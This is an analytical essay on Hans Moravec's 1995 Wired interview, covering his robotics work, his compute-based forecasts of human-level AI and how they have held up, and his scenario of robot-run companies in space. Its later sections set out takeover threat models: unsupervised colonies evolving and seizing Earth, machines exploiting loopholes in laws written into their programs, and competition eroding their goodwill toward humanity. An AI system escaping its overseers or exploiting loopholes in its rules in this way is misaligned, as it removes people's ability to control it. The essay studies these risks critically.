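# "Superhumanism": Hans Moravec's 1995 Wired interview on robots succeeding humanity

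## The interview and the ideas behind it

*Superhumanism*, by Charles Platt, is a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec that Wired magazine published in October 1995. Moravec, then a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Platt that robots would match human intelligence by 2040 and would later displace us, and that this was the best outcome we could hope for. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, or "mind children", who would take over from us much as children take over from their parents.

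Platt, a science fiction writer, visited Moravec in his office and typed on a laptop while Moravec explained his ideas, which took about an hour. The article mixes direct quotation with Platt's paraphrase, and the difference sometimes matters. For example, the happy ending depends on the claim that future machines should keep many human priorities and values, but that claim is in Platt's words, not a direct quotation. Platt also challenges Moravec, asking who will buy anything if nobody earns a wage, why companies without people in them would pay their taxes, and what will happen to people who want none of this. Moravec answers cheerfully and sometimes concedes more than he does in his essays.

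In Moravec's scenario, universal robots are mass-produced machines that do many different physical jobs by running different programs. They improve over four generations until, around 2040, they do every job at least as well as people. Robot-run companies produce everything, and taxes on them pay everyone a pension from birth. Some of the companies move research into space. When a parent company fails, its research division in space evolves without supervision, competes with others like it, and turns the matter around it into computing machinery. Moravec calls the region this creates cyberspace. It expands to Earth, and humanity ends quickly and painlessly. The machines, curious about their origins, then re-create past people and their world in simulation, so many times that Moravec thinks we are probably living in a re-creation now.

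### Five hours to cross a room

Moravec was building robots long before he began predicting their future. He made his first at ten, from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor, according to *Hans P. Moravec*, his official biography, and he spent the 1970s at Stanford University trying to get a machine across a room. His 1980 doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, describes the result, the Stanford Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table with a television camera and a radio link to a computer. It rolled a metre, stopped and took several pictures. The program used the apparent shift of objects between pictures to calculate their distance, marked whatever stood up from the ground as an obstacle, planned a path around it and sent the Cart another metre. Each step took ten to fifteen minutes. An indoor course of 20 metres took about five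 hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted, as Moravec noted in *Robots That Rove* (1984). Outdoors, the Cart avoided two obstacles and hit a third, partly because the shadows moved while the program was running.

Moravec recalled to Platt that his robot had to travel 90 feet, rather more than 20 metres, and arrived three times out of four. The machines he built after moving to Carnegie Mellon in 1980 were about ten times better in speed and accuracy, but they remained brittle. When several small sensing errors happened to agree, the robot would calculate high confidence in the wrong result and drive into a wall.

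In 1984 Moravec replaced the video cameras with cheaper sensors, ten-dollar Polaroid range finders that measure distance by timing an echo. The new program mapped the space around the robot, whereas the old one had tracked only objects. Each reading added a little evidence that some patch of space was full or empty, so one false echo did little harm. With these changes the robot navigated reliably and fairly fast, which surprised Moravec. He later made such maps from camera images too. One example from 1997, in his online preview of the second chapter of *Robot* (1998), divides part of an office six metres square and two metres high into about four million cells.

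In 1995 Moravec was working towards a household robot. The mobile robots then on sale steered by markers on floors and walls, and one that delivered hospital linen had missed a marker and fallen down a flight of stairs. Moravec wanted a robot that a customer could unpack, show a job and trust to do it. He was aiming for the intelligence of a very small fish. The robot would use stereo pictures to build a model of its surroundings, made up of about a million cells, once a second. He estimated that this would require 500 MIPS (million instructions per second, his usual measure of computing power), when a good personal computer had 200.

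### Why seeing is harder than chess

Moravec spent ten years getting a robot to cross a room while colleagues wrote programs that proved theorems, which probably made him wonder whose problem was harder. In his February 1995 essay *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, he noted that two chess computers at his university ranked among the top hundred players in the world, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person. Reasoning that people find hard is easier for computers than the seeing and moving that people find easy, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made much the same observation in the 1980s.

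Moravec used evolution to explain why it is easier to build a machine that plays chess well than one that clears a table. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive for hundreds of millions of years, and became so good at both that we no longer notice the skill. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we do it badly, so a machine can match us at it much more easily.

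The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it describes what AI researchers find worth working on but does not predict which problems will prove hard. A selection effect could produce the pattern. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract no research, and tasks that are hopeless for both attract little, which leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Ege Erdil, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), still finds the paradox a useful guide to which jobs will resist automation. He notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Such examples cannot settle the matter, since anyone can pick ones that fit their view. But Moravec's robotics depended on a narrower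 claim, that perception takes far more computation than formal reasoning, and he had counted operations to support it.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

Moravec began this counting at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that human vision applies about a thousand simple operations to every image, at ten images a second. One such operation on a million-pixel picture took at least 160 seconds on the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories. He concluded that these machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for seeing and hearing, and that the shortage was distorting the whole field because researchers were spending years looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them to people designing an aeroplane without an adequate engine, and wrote that with enough power anything will fly.

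His supervisor, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly estimated at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), his notes on an early version of Moravec's paper, McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, but thought that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough.

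McCarthy also argued that if speed is all that is missing, a slow computer should still be able to do the job slowly. By Moravec's figures, a full analysis of one picture needed a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would cut the wait to nine hours, so he should have been able to demonstrate the brute-force solution on a single picture. He could not, because nobody knew which thousand operations to run. Moravec's essay offers a partial answer. Fast machines let researchers try many schemes and keep what works, whereas at two days a picture they can try almost nothing. On that view, computing power matters mainly because it makes experiments practical. McCarthy partly conceded this, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power.

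Moravec grew less conciliatory with time. In his preview of the third chapter of *Robot* (1998), he described a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when computers became vastly cheaper but AI laboratories bought smaller ones for more people, so that a typical program still had about 1 MIPS to run on. Chess programs were the exception, because they got special hardware, and they improved steadily until they reached the world championship. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), that many researchers had avoided chess and vision because those fields looked limited by computing power. He said these researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster hardware to help there. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to extract only the conscious surface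 of thought, when most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of computation and stored knowledge. He conceded that a sudden flood of computing power would expose other bottlenecks.

I think Moravec's own career supports both men. The breakthrough of 1984 owed more to a better idea than to a faster computer, but the idea worked partly because it required less computation, since a sonar echo carries far less data than a picture.

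### Evolution without genes

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) places his work on robots within a history of life, which he condensed in *After Life* (1989). Genes evolve by blind trial and error, and they took billions of years to produce nervous systems that can learn. Learning is a quicker kind of evolution, because an animal can try something new without growing a new body. Once animals could pass on what they had learned, by example and then by language, culture began to evolve too, and in a few years it now rediscovers techniques that took biology millions. So far culture has depended on human brains. Moravec expected that dependence to end when machines can think as well as we do, and he expected those machines to design their own successors. He wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and welcomed the prospect.

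Most of this was already in the 1978 essay. I think the weak point is the word "progeny", and many readers would probably agree. Moravec told Platt that evolution is the selection and growth of information passed from one generation to the next. If information is what matters, machines that learn everything from us are as much our heirs as our children are. Someone who cares more about people than about the information they carry can accept the entire history and still not consider the machines family.

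### What was new in 1995

Very little of the scenario was new to anyone who had followed Moravec. The robot generations appear in *After Life* and again in *The Universal Robot* (1991). *After Life* also covers uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, under the heading "Transmigration". *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), a short piece first published with a set of talks for librarians, already describes competing machines that turn the inhabited universe into cyberspace and replay human history so many times that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays. It doesn't cover the economics, which appear in the February 1995 essay along with nearly everything else he told Platt eight months later: the pensions, the companies with laws written into their programs, the seed colony on an asteroid and the research division that outlives its parent firm.

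In the essay, the wild machines of space originate from orphaned companies and from "ex-humans", people who give up their legal standing and their right to live on Earth in exchange for unlimited self-improvement. Platt's account omits the ex-humans, and so leaves out the one way living people might have joined the succession themselves. The ending also differs. In the essay, cyberspace records whatever it absorbs, so the inhabitants of Earth may carry on as simulations without noticing, and earlier ages are reconstructed as well. In the interview, humanity ends first and the machines work out afterwards what it was like. The machines also care more about us in the interview. Moravec told Platt that they will care about us as we care about the origins of life, whereas the essay compares their interest to the occasional thought a human gives to bacteria.

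In February Moravec had written that properly adjusted laws should make robot-run companies extraordinarily trustworthy. But when Platt called the arrangement fundamentally unstable, Moravec agreed.

Platt also mentions a new book by Moravec, which had no publisher yet, and quotes its phrase "Earth's small-minded biological natives". The same phrase occurs in the February essay, which refers back to a "chapter two" and so must come from a book manuscript. Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* covers an earlier stage of that manuscript, then titled *The Age of Mind*, which Bantam was to publish in early 1994. The excerpt printed with the interview matches passages of the essay almost word for word. Bantam evidently dropped out, and the book almost certainly became *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, which Oxford University Press published in 1999. It likewise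 describes robots evolving from the bottom up, reaching human level by 2040 and becoming our evolutionary heirs.

Platt reports Moravec's confidence as "at least 50 percent" but doesn't make clear how much of the scenario the figure covers. It comes in a passage about unemployment, just before Moravec offers Europe's jobless rate as an early sign, so he may have meant only the automated economy. If he meant the whole scenario, the estimate is bold. The scenario can be split into five steps (human-level robots by 2040, an economy without workers, free evolution in space, the takeover, and the re-creation). For all five to have even odds of happening, each would need a probability of about 87 percent, given the ones before it.

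Moravec did not think anyone could do much to change course. He told Platt that people like him were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that progress happens to people as natural evolution does. This view follows from *Mind Children*, but it is harder to reconcile with his earlier remark in the interview that everything depends on how we design the machines and their laws, and that this will be the most important thing humanity ever does. Perhaps he believed that people could choose how the succession happened but not whether it did. But the choice he described to Platt was whether to buy a housecleaning robot and then each cleverer model, and he expected people to buy them.

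## The timetable to 2040 and how it has held up

Moravec arrived at 2040 by estimating how much computing a human brain does and when a machine that powerful would be cheap enough to put in a robot. He assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at roughly its historical rate, that a computer with the brain's processing power would be enough for human-level intelligence, and that researchers would reach that level by building robots. The assumption about cheaper computing has held up well, but the one about robots has not, and the one about the brain is harder to judge.

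### From the retina to the brain

Moravec could not measure the computation in a whole brain, so he started with the retina, a piece of nerve tissue whose job he knew how to program. The retina, at the back of the eye, processes each image before anything reaches the rest of the brain. It handles roughly ten images a second and sends its output along about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 instructions for each of a million patches, ten times a second, or a billion instructions per second (1,000 MIPS).

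He then had to decide how many retinas' worth of computing a brain contains. In *Mind Children* he scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at ten trillion operations per second (ten million MIPS), or ten thousand retinas. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times the size of a retina. This raised his figure for human equivalence, the point at which a computer matches the brain's processing power, to 100 million MIPS.

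The multiplication is correct, but the ratios are rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The brain has about 30,000 times the volume of a retina measuring a full square centimetre, so his figure of 100,000 requires a retina about a third of that size. Counting neurons is no more reliable. In the same paper he gives the brain 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower human equivalence to a million MIPS.

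Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, matched a 3-million-MIPS computer at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But Moravec had no independent measure of that fraction, so the agreement proves little.

Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may fit in far more computing. Sandberg counted the signals passing between groups of about 100 neurons and got ten billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec replied that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". He granted that the retina is not typical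 but did not know which way this biased the result. Evolution may have made the retina unusually efficient because it has to be thin, or the same constraint may have left it worse designed than the rest of the brain.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. The researcher Joe Carlsmith concluded that the brain probably does between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of a dispute over AI forecasting. The estimate in *Mind Children* is at the bottom of that range, and the 1998 estimate is ten times higher. Errors of this size shift the forecast date less than they might seem to, because computing power grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years, a tenfold error about the brain moves the date by less than seven years. A ten-thousandfold error, the width of Carlsmith's range,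 would move it by about 27 years.

### A century of cheaper computing

For the other half of the forecast, Moravec plotted how much computing $1,000 would buy, using figures on about a hundred machines (150 by 1998), starting with the mechanical calculators of 1900. The amount grew a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, the latter equivalent to doubling every two years. He found that the doubling time then shrank to 18 months in the 1980s and to about a year in the late 1990s.

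Moravec knew that engineers kept predicting an end to this trend, as they had in the mid-1970s, when the smallest chip features were about three micrometres across, and again in 1996. The earlier predictions were wrong because laboratories already had solutions that the industry adopted when it needed them, and he expected the same to happen again. He chose $1,000 as the price to watch because a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only if it costs less than a human.

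Moravec expected a 500 MIPS robot computer in 2000. By this report's calculation, not his, going from there to ten million MIPS in 2040 would take about 14.3 doublings, or one every 2.8 years. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take 17.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Both rates are slower than any he had measured since the war, so the timetable left some room for delay.

The timetable's starting point, 500 MIPS in 2000, arrived on time. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for Scientific American, Moravec noted that Apple was selling a laptop with more than 500 MIPS for $1,600 in 1999. Alexander puts the 2020 price of 10<sup>17</sup> operations at about one dollar. At that price, a $1,000 computer running continuously for three years would do about a trillion operations per second, or a million MIPS. That is two thousand times the 2000 figure, a doubling every 1.8 years.

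Progress has since slowed. Alexander reports that the price of computing was halving about every 2.5 years on the longer trend, and every three to four years more recently. At those rates, a $1,000 machine would reach ten million MIPS between about 2028 and 2033, and 100 million between about 2037 and 2047. These dates are rough, partly because MIPS and the operations that AI researchers pay for are different units, and using the peak speed of a graphics processor would give earlier dates. But they fit the forecast in *Mind Children* of ten million MIPS for $1,000 by 2030. The essayist Gwern, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), calls that forecast "remarkably accurate". The 1998 forecast of 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030 was probably too optimistic.

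### Did he predict human-level AI for 2010?

Moravec told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to reach human equivalence by the mid-1980s, using an array of cheap microcomputers. Around 1978 he calculated slightly more carefully and decided it would take another 20 years and a supercomputer. The first date had already passed without human equivalence when Platt interviewed him in 1995, and the second, about 1998, soon did too.

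In 2004 Moravec explained the reasoning behind his early dates. He had first estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations per second by counting how often neurons switch. A million of Intel's new single-chip computers might supply that much, and he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect them within ten years for a few billion dollars. When no such programme appeared, he assumed spending like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too and had begun to ask when computers powerful enough would be cheap. His early dates failed partly because nobody paid for the machine and partly because he had underestimated the power it would need. His estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998.

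Moravec's predicted date for human-level machines kept moving later. *Mind Children* has a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. In the interview he gave 2040, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. A joke among forecasters, called Platt's law after the same Charles Platt, is that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Moravec's date receded faster than that, moving 66 years between 1974 and 1999, from about 1984 to 2050.

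The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes another failed prediction to Moravec. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary conversation in which Moravec projects human-level AI for "2010 or thereabouts", when supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second. Several readers objected that the real Moravec had not predicted this. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030.

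The objection seems right. Moravec no longer expected anyone to devote a supercomputer to AI. In his 1998 paper he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. In *The Universal Robot*, written three years after *Mind Children*, he predicted reasoning robots for the 2030s. The supercomputer came early. Yudkowsky dates it to 2008, but Moravec reports that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Apple computers by 2004, for about six million dollars, and measured more than ten trillion operations per second.

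Yudkowsky's more general criticism applies whatever date Moravec predicted. He argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec could plot only the available computing power. Yudkowsky compares forecasting from that alone to noticing that a brain runs on about 20 watts and predicting that AI will arrive in the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

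In reply, Carl Shulman, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, argued that faster hardware explains more of AI's past progress than human effort does, partly because it lets researchers run more experiments. Paul Christiano said that modern software would have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, while modern hardware would have cut that budget more than a thousandfold. But he added that the old programs could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware. This is a serious problem for the view that hardware is sufficient, but it is less of a problem for Moravec, who expected people to invent better programs once they had faster machines.

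Alexander also relays the criticism that Moravec overlooked training, the enormous computation needed to make an AI system before anyone can use it. This is not quite fair, because in 1998 Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would work through large sets of training data and copy the results into every robot. Even that may be much too little computation. A machine with a thousand times the power he estimated for the brain would perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast Yudkowsky was attacking, gave most weight to estimates of 10<sup>30</sup> or more.

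### The robots are late

Platt's article has dates for five stages, from a machine that can find its way around to one that can do anything.

| Date | What Moravec promised | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Robots find their way through cluttered places without markers or expert installation | Roughly met, a few years late |
| 2010 | Universal robots clean bathrooms, repair cars and do factory assembly | Not met |
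| 2020 | Robots learn from success and failure | Met by software, but not by a universal robot |
| 2030 | Robots plan by trying out actions in a model of the world | Not yet due; software plans well, robots much less so |
| 2040 | No job that people do better | Not yet due; AI is ahead in abstract work and behind in manual work |

The timetable has held up best on navigation. By 2004 Seegrid, which Moravec co-founded, was building vehicles that steered by sight using about a billion operations per second, a speed he equated with a guppy's brainpower. Driverless taxis are now far more capable but still need human help. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, cars from Google's taxi service, Waymo, blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what they should do. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also describes workers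 who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger has left open.

Handling objects has gone much worse. Robots that run on modern AI struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables, according to The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*, whose title compares them to a language model from 2019. In November 2026, AIhub (2026) was still asking a panel of academics whether humanoids were the future of robotics. That month, in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) described a care-home robot that fetches coffee, makes beds and considers several possible outcomes before it acts. This robot closely resembles Moravec's third generation, which he expected by 2030, but they set the scene in 2036 and say it will remain fiction unless robots become safe enough.

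Moravec's prediction of learning robots for 2020 was partly right. He described a machine that tries different ways of doing a task, keeps statistics on the results, and receives internal signals of reward and punishment. AI researchers now train software by reward in much this way, and DeepMind had used such methods to master the computer game StarCraft before 2020. But nobody had built the second-generation universal robot that was supposed to do the learning by then, because there was no first generation to improve.

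### Thinking before cleaning

In Moravec's timetable, robots master physical work first and reasoning last. Platt describes companies automating in the same order, starting with the assembly line and moving through bookkeeping and product design to management. So far, AI has advanced faster in reasoning than in physical work. By late 2026, AI systems were proving long-open mathematical conjectures and writing much of the software at leading AI companies, but people still had to clean bathrooms.

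Moravec's own paradox gave him good reason to expect this. In 1998 he compared the advance of computers to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination on the high peaks. That order matches what happened much better than the timetable does. He made one large error by also putting social interaction on the peaks, since computers learned to hold a conversation long before they could reliably load a dishwasher.

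Moravec put the reasoning robots last because reasoning programs would first need a robot's model of the world, built up over decades of seeing and handling things. He expected the AI industry to keep improving these programs separately, and thought they would be "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. But they could work only with small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared for them, and could not reason about a kitchen without the robot's model. Platt calls this model the hardest problem in AI and gives examples of what it must contain, such as why people wear raincoats and when food has spoiled. Language models learned a great deal of this from text, without bodies.

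Moravec's general bet on computing power did well, but he had also bet against the method that made this possible. In 1991 he listed neural networks and massive parallelism among the fads of the previous decade, and expected a robot's mind to run on perhaps ten conventional processors. Today's AI runs neural networks on massively parallel hardware. In 2026 Moravec said that AI was broadly on track but that he had expected separately programmed modules, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026).

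Moravec also cited European unemployment as a sign that the automated economy was already on its way. He believed the rate was "up to around 15 percent" and would essentially never fall again. He was wrong on both counts. The European Union's rate was nearer 10 or 11 percent in 1995 (though Spain's was far higher). It fell over the following decade, rose again after the financial crisis, and was about 6 percent by the mid-2020s. Robots could hardly have caused the unemployment, since he also told Platt that the market for mobile robots barely existed.

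### From too early to too late

2040 looked early for most of the time since 1995. Cotra's 2020 report gave even odds of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, by 2052. The forecasting site Metaculus had the same median date for its own question about advanced AI, and a survey of 352 experts gave a median of 2062 for machines that outperform people at every task, as Alexander reports.

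Some forecasters now expect the most important part of Moravec's timetable much sooner. The AI Futures Project announced in November 2026 that all the contributors to its latest update thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times, and Lifland and colleagues warn that their own modelling may contain errors.

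Moravec's prediction for 2040 covers every job, including plumbing, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not fulfil it. Brooks expects the dexterity of humanoid robots that are ready for use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and thinks walking ones will stay too dangerous to work close to people without new kinds of mechanical systems. AI could take over AI research by 2027 and Brooks could still be right. In that case, whether Moravec's date holds would depend largely on how quickly the AI could design a better hand and how quickly factories could build it.

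## From robot-run companies to a takeover from space

In Moravec's scenario, the takeover begins when companies buy robots because they cost less than workers, and keep buying them until they have no human employees. Platt explains why even executives could be replaced. He argues that many jobs consist of tasks that need little "humanness", and that decisions about law, design or profit follow logically from facts, so a machine that has all the facts should be able to make them. He was extrapolating from the expert systems of the time, programs that gave advice in fields such as medicine and geology. His argument describes management poorly, because the facts are usually incomplete and people disagree about what they want. But his conclusion has held up better than his reasoning. In July 2026 Fortune reported on a start-up, Foundational Industries, that wants AI to run an entire factory.

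A company run entirely by robots is a mixture of mobile, fixed and microscopic machines. Each can send whatever it learns to the rest as easily as it could send a program.

### Retirement from birth

People without wages still need an income. Moravec pointed out that retired people already live on wealth that industry creates. As industry becomes more productive, people can retire earlier, and once it needs no workers they can retire at birth. Governments tax the companies and pay everyone a lifetime pension.

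Moravec had described the transition to Blair a couple of years before. He said workers' contributions to America's Social Security system could not support the growing number of retired people, so the government would have to subsidise it from general revenue, including taxes on companies. It could then keep lowering the retirement age to cover people who had lost their jobs to automation, starting with the oldest. Poor countries would benefit too, he thought, because a robot factory doesn't need skilled local workers and could pay tax to the population wherever it was built. International rules would protect countries too weak to insist on such payments themselves. Moravec accepted that he was proposing redistribution, as in socialist societies, "despite my free-market reflexes". He saw no point in rewarding people for working harder when even the best workers could not match a machine.

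An automated economy could afford to replace people's wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose control of society without a sudden takeover, notes that labour has received about 60 percent of American output for over a century. Replacing all those wages would take 60 percent of today's output, but only 6 percent if automation made the economy ten times larger.

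Whether governments would keep paying is less certain. A state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, while companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy. Platt worried that robot-run companies would cheat on their taxes, but companies with enough influence could get the tax abolished. Moravec told Blair that Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates showed what was possible, because almost everybody there was rich. These examples are not very reassuring, because both countries are monarchies that grew rich on oil without having to tax their citizens' wages, and most of their residents are foreign workers with no claim on that wealth.

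The pension also depends on who counts as a person. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers a world in which people can upload their minds and copy them. If every copy were entitled to a minimum income, the programme would soon go bankrupt unless someone limited either the copying or the pension, because people could make copies much faster than any economy could grow.

### Laws in the program

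In his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec called universal robots "literal-minded slaves". Robot-run companies are supposed to be equally obedient, because their programs contain laws that make them behave well and pay their taxes. But the programs also make them compete, and Platt objected that the companies would look for loopholes, as human businesses do, and might steal from one another.

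Moravec admitted that a malfunction could always produce a rogue company. Law-abiding companies would then suppress it, economically or by force, and antitrust clauses would require any company that grew dangerously large to split up. Platt replied that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and he expected drafting these laws to occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

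His answer covers malfunctions but not loopholes. A company that finds a loophole is doing what its program allows, so the companies policing it may see nothing to punish. If they run similar programs, they may start using the loophole themselves. The break-ups stop any one company from taking over, but they also keep up the competition that makes loopholes worth finding.

### A bankruptcy in the asteroid belt

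Companies that must keep costs down look for cheap energy, cheap materials and few regulations, and the asteroid belt offers all three. Robots don't need air, weightlessness doesn't disorient them, and shielding protects them from radiation. A small "seed colony" could use local ores and sunlight to build everything it needed, including copies of itself. It could drop finished goods to Earth, or do research too hazardous for Earth and radio the encrypted results to its parent company.

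This should be safe as long as people control the parent companies and the parent companies control these colonies. But if a company goes out of business, its research division is left in space with no supervision. "The result is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife," Moravec told Platt.

An ordinary company failure and a single lapse of supervision are therefore enough for this scenario, even if no machine is hostile. Such a lapse would also be hard to avoid for long. If there were fifty colonies, and each had a one percent chance a year of losing its owner, the chance that none would lose its owner in ten years would be less than one percent.

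Bankruptcy does not normally leave valuable property without an owner. A self-copying factory might well be the company's best asset, and its creditors would want to sell it to a competitor. Designers could also make a colony shut down when it lost contact with Earth. Bostrom also suggests encrypting the control systems of self-copying machines so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the copy. An abandoned factory with this encryption would keep making the same products until it wore out.

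These precautions would work better for a factory than for a research division, which exists to invent things and might redesign itself. A company that feared losing an expensive colony to a broken radio would also have reason to leave out the automatic shutdown. If many colonies had such a mechanism, the few in which it failed would be the ones that multiplied. Moravec's scenario could still happen, but it would require more carelessness than he mentions.

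### Why thinking beats fighting

Moravec expected the abandoned machines to evolve quickly, turning all the local material into more machines and using all the available sunlight to power them. He thought they would rarely go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces".

The machines would compete mainly by being clever. As Moravec explained to Blair, those at the outer edge of the settled region could still claim new territory, but those in the interior would be surrounded by neighbours and have to do more with what they already owned. Matter would be more useful to them as a computer than as a tool or a lump of rock, so they would gradually turn it into computers, with ever smaller parts to get more thinking out of the same material. Physical action would almost disappear. The whole interior would become cyberspace, where the machines would compete to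 spread their ideas and ways of thinking.

Moravec saw enormous room for this. The draft of his book that appeared with the interview cites the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information can fit into a region of a given size and energy. He estimated that it allows a million bits in a single hydrogen atom. He therefore expected activity at the subatomic level, and told Platt that cyberspace would look from the outside like a warmly glowing region of space, with hardly anything visible on a human scale.

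The argument against war works best among machines of similar strength. It doesn't protect anyone a machine can easily defeat. By then that includes everyone on Earth, because the machines in space have developed without restrictions and far surpassed their relatives on Earth. Eventually they want Earth for themselves. Moravec doubted that humanity would survive this for long, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" because people would not understand what was happening to them. In the book draft, cyberspace expands as fast as any warning could travel.

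It is easier to believe that the takeover would be swift than painless. Even if the final stage took moments, the machines might affect life on Earth long before it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that looks prosperous while AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities. That could happen while companies were still paying the pensions. Huxiu describes a possible ending to Moravec's scenario in which the robots return from space to destroy what remains of their biological ancestors. One question in Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* is whether the promise of a painless takeover was naive. As an argument it probably was, since Moravec explains why people would be helpless but not why they wouldn't suffer.

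### Would the machines still care?

The happy ending requires the machines to stay interested enough in us to re-create us later. Platt's reason to expect this is that they develop from our initial programming, as a child develops from its parents' DNA, and should therefore keep many of our values. But Moravec also expects unsupervised competition to change almost everything else about them, including the matter they are made of, and he doesn't explain why their values would be the exception.

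Selection can remove the machines' goodwill toward humanity even if no machine decides to abandon it. Suppose half the machines spend one percent of their resources helping humanity, and as a result multiply one percent less in each generation than the other half. The machines that help make up 27 percent of the population after 100 generations and less than one percent after 500. If a generation takes a week, 500 generations take less than ten years.

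Bostrom describes how the same process could eliminate much more than goodwill. In one scenario, uploaded minds save effort by hiring specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decision-making. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose ground to more efficient competitors. The result could be a very capable society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but competition leaves no time for love, humour or play. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He points out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved itself fitter without being better, and argues that we have no good reason to assume evolution will keep producing things we value.

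Moravec told Platt that in cyberspace "almost everything that happens is meaningful". He seems to have meant that all matter would be put to use. On Bostrom's account, all of it could be computing with no one there to find the results meaningful, which is a serious problem for Moravec.

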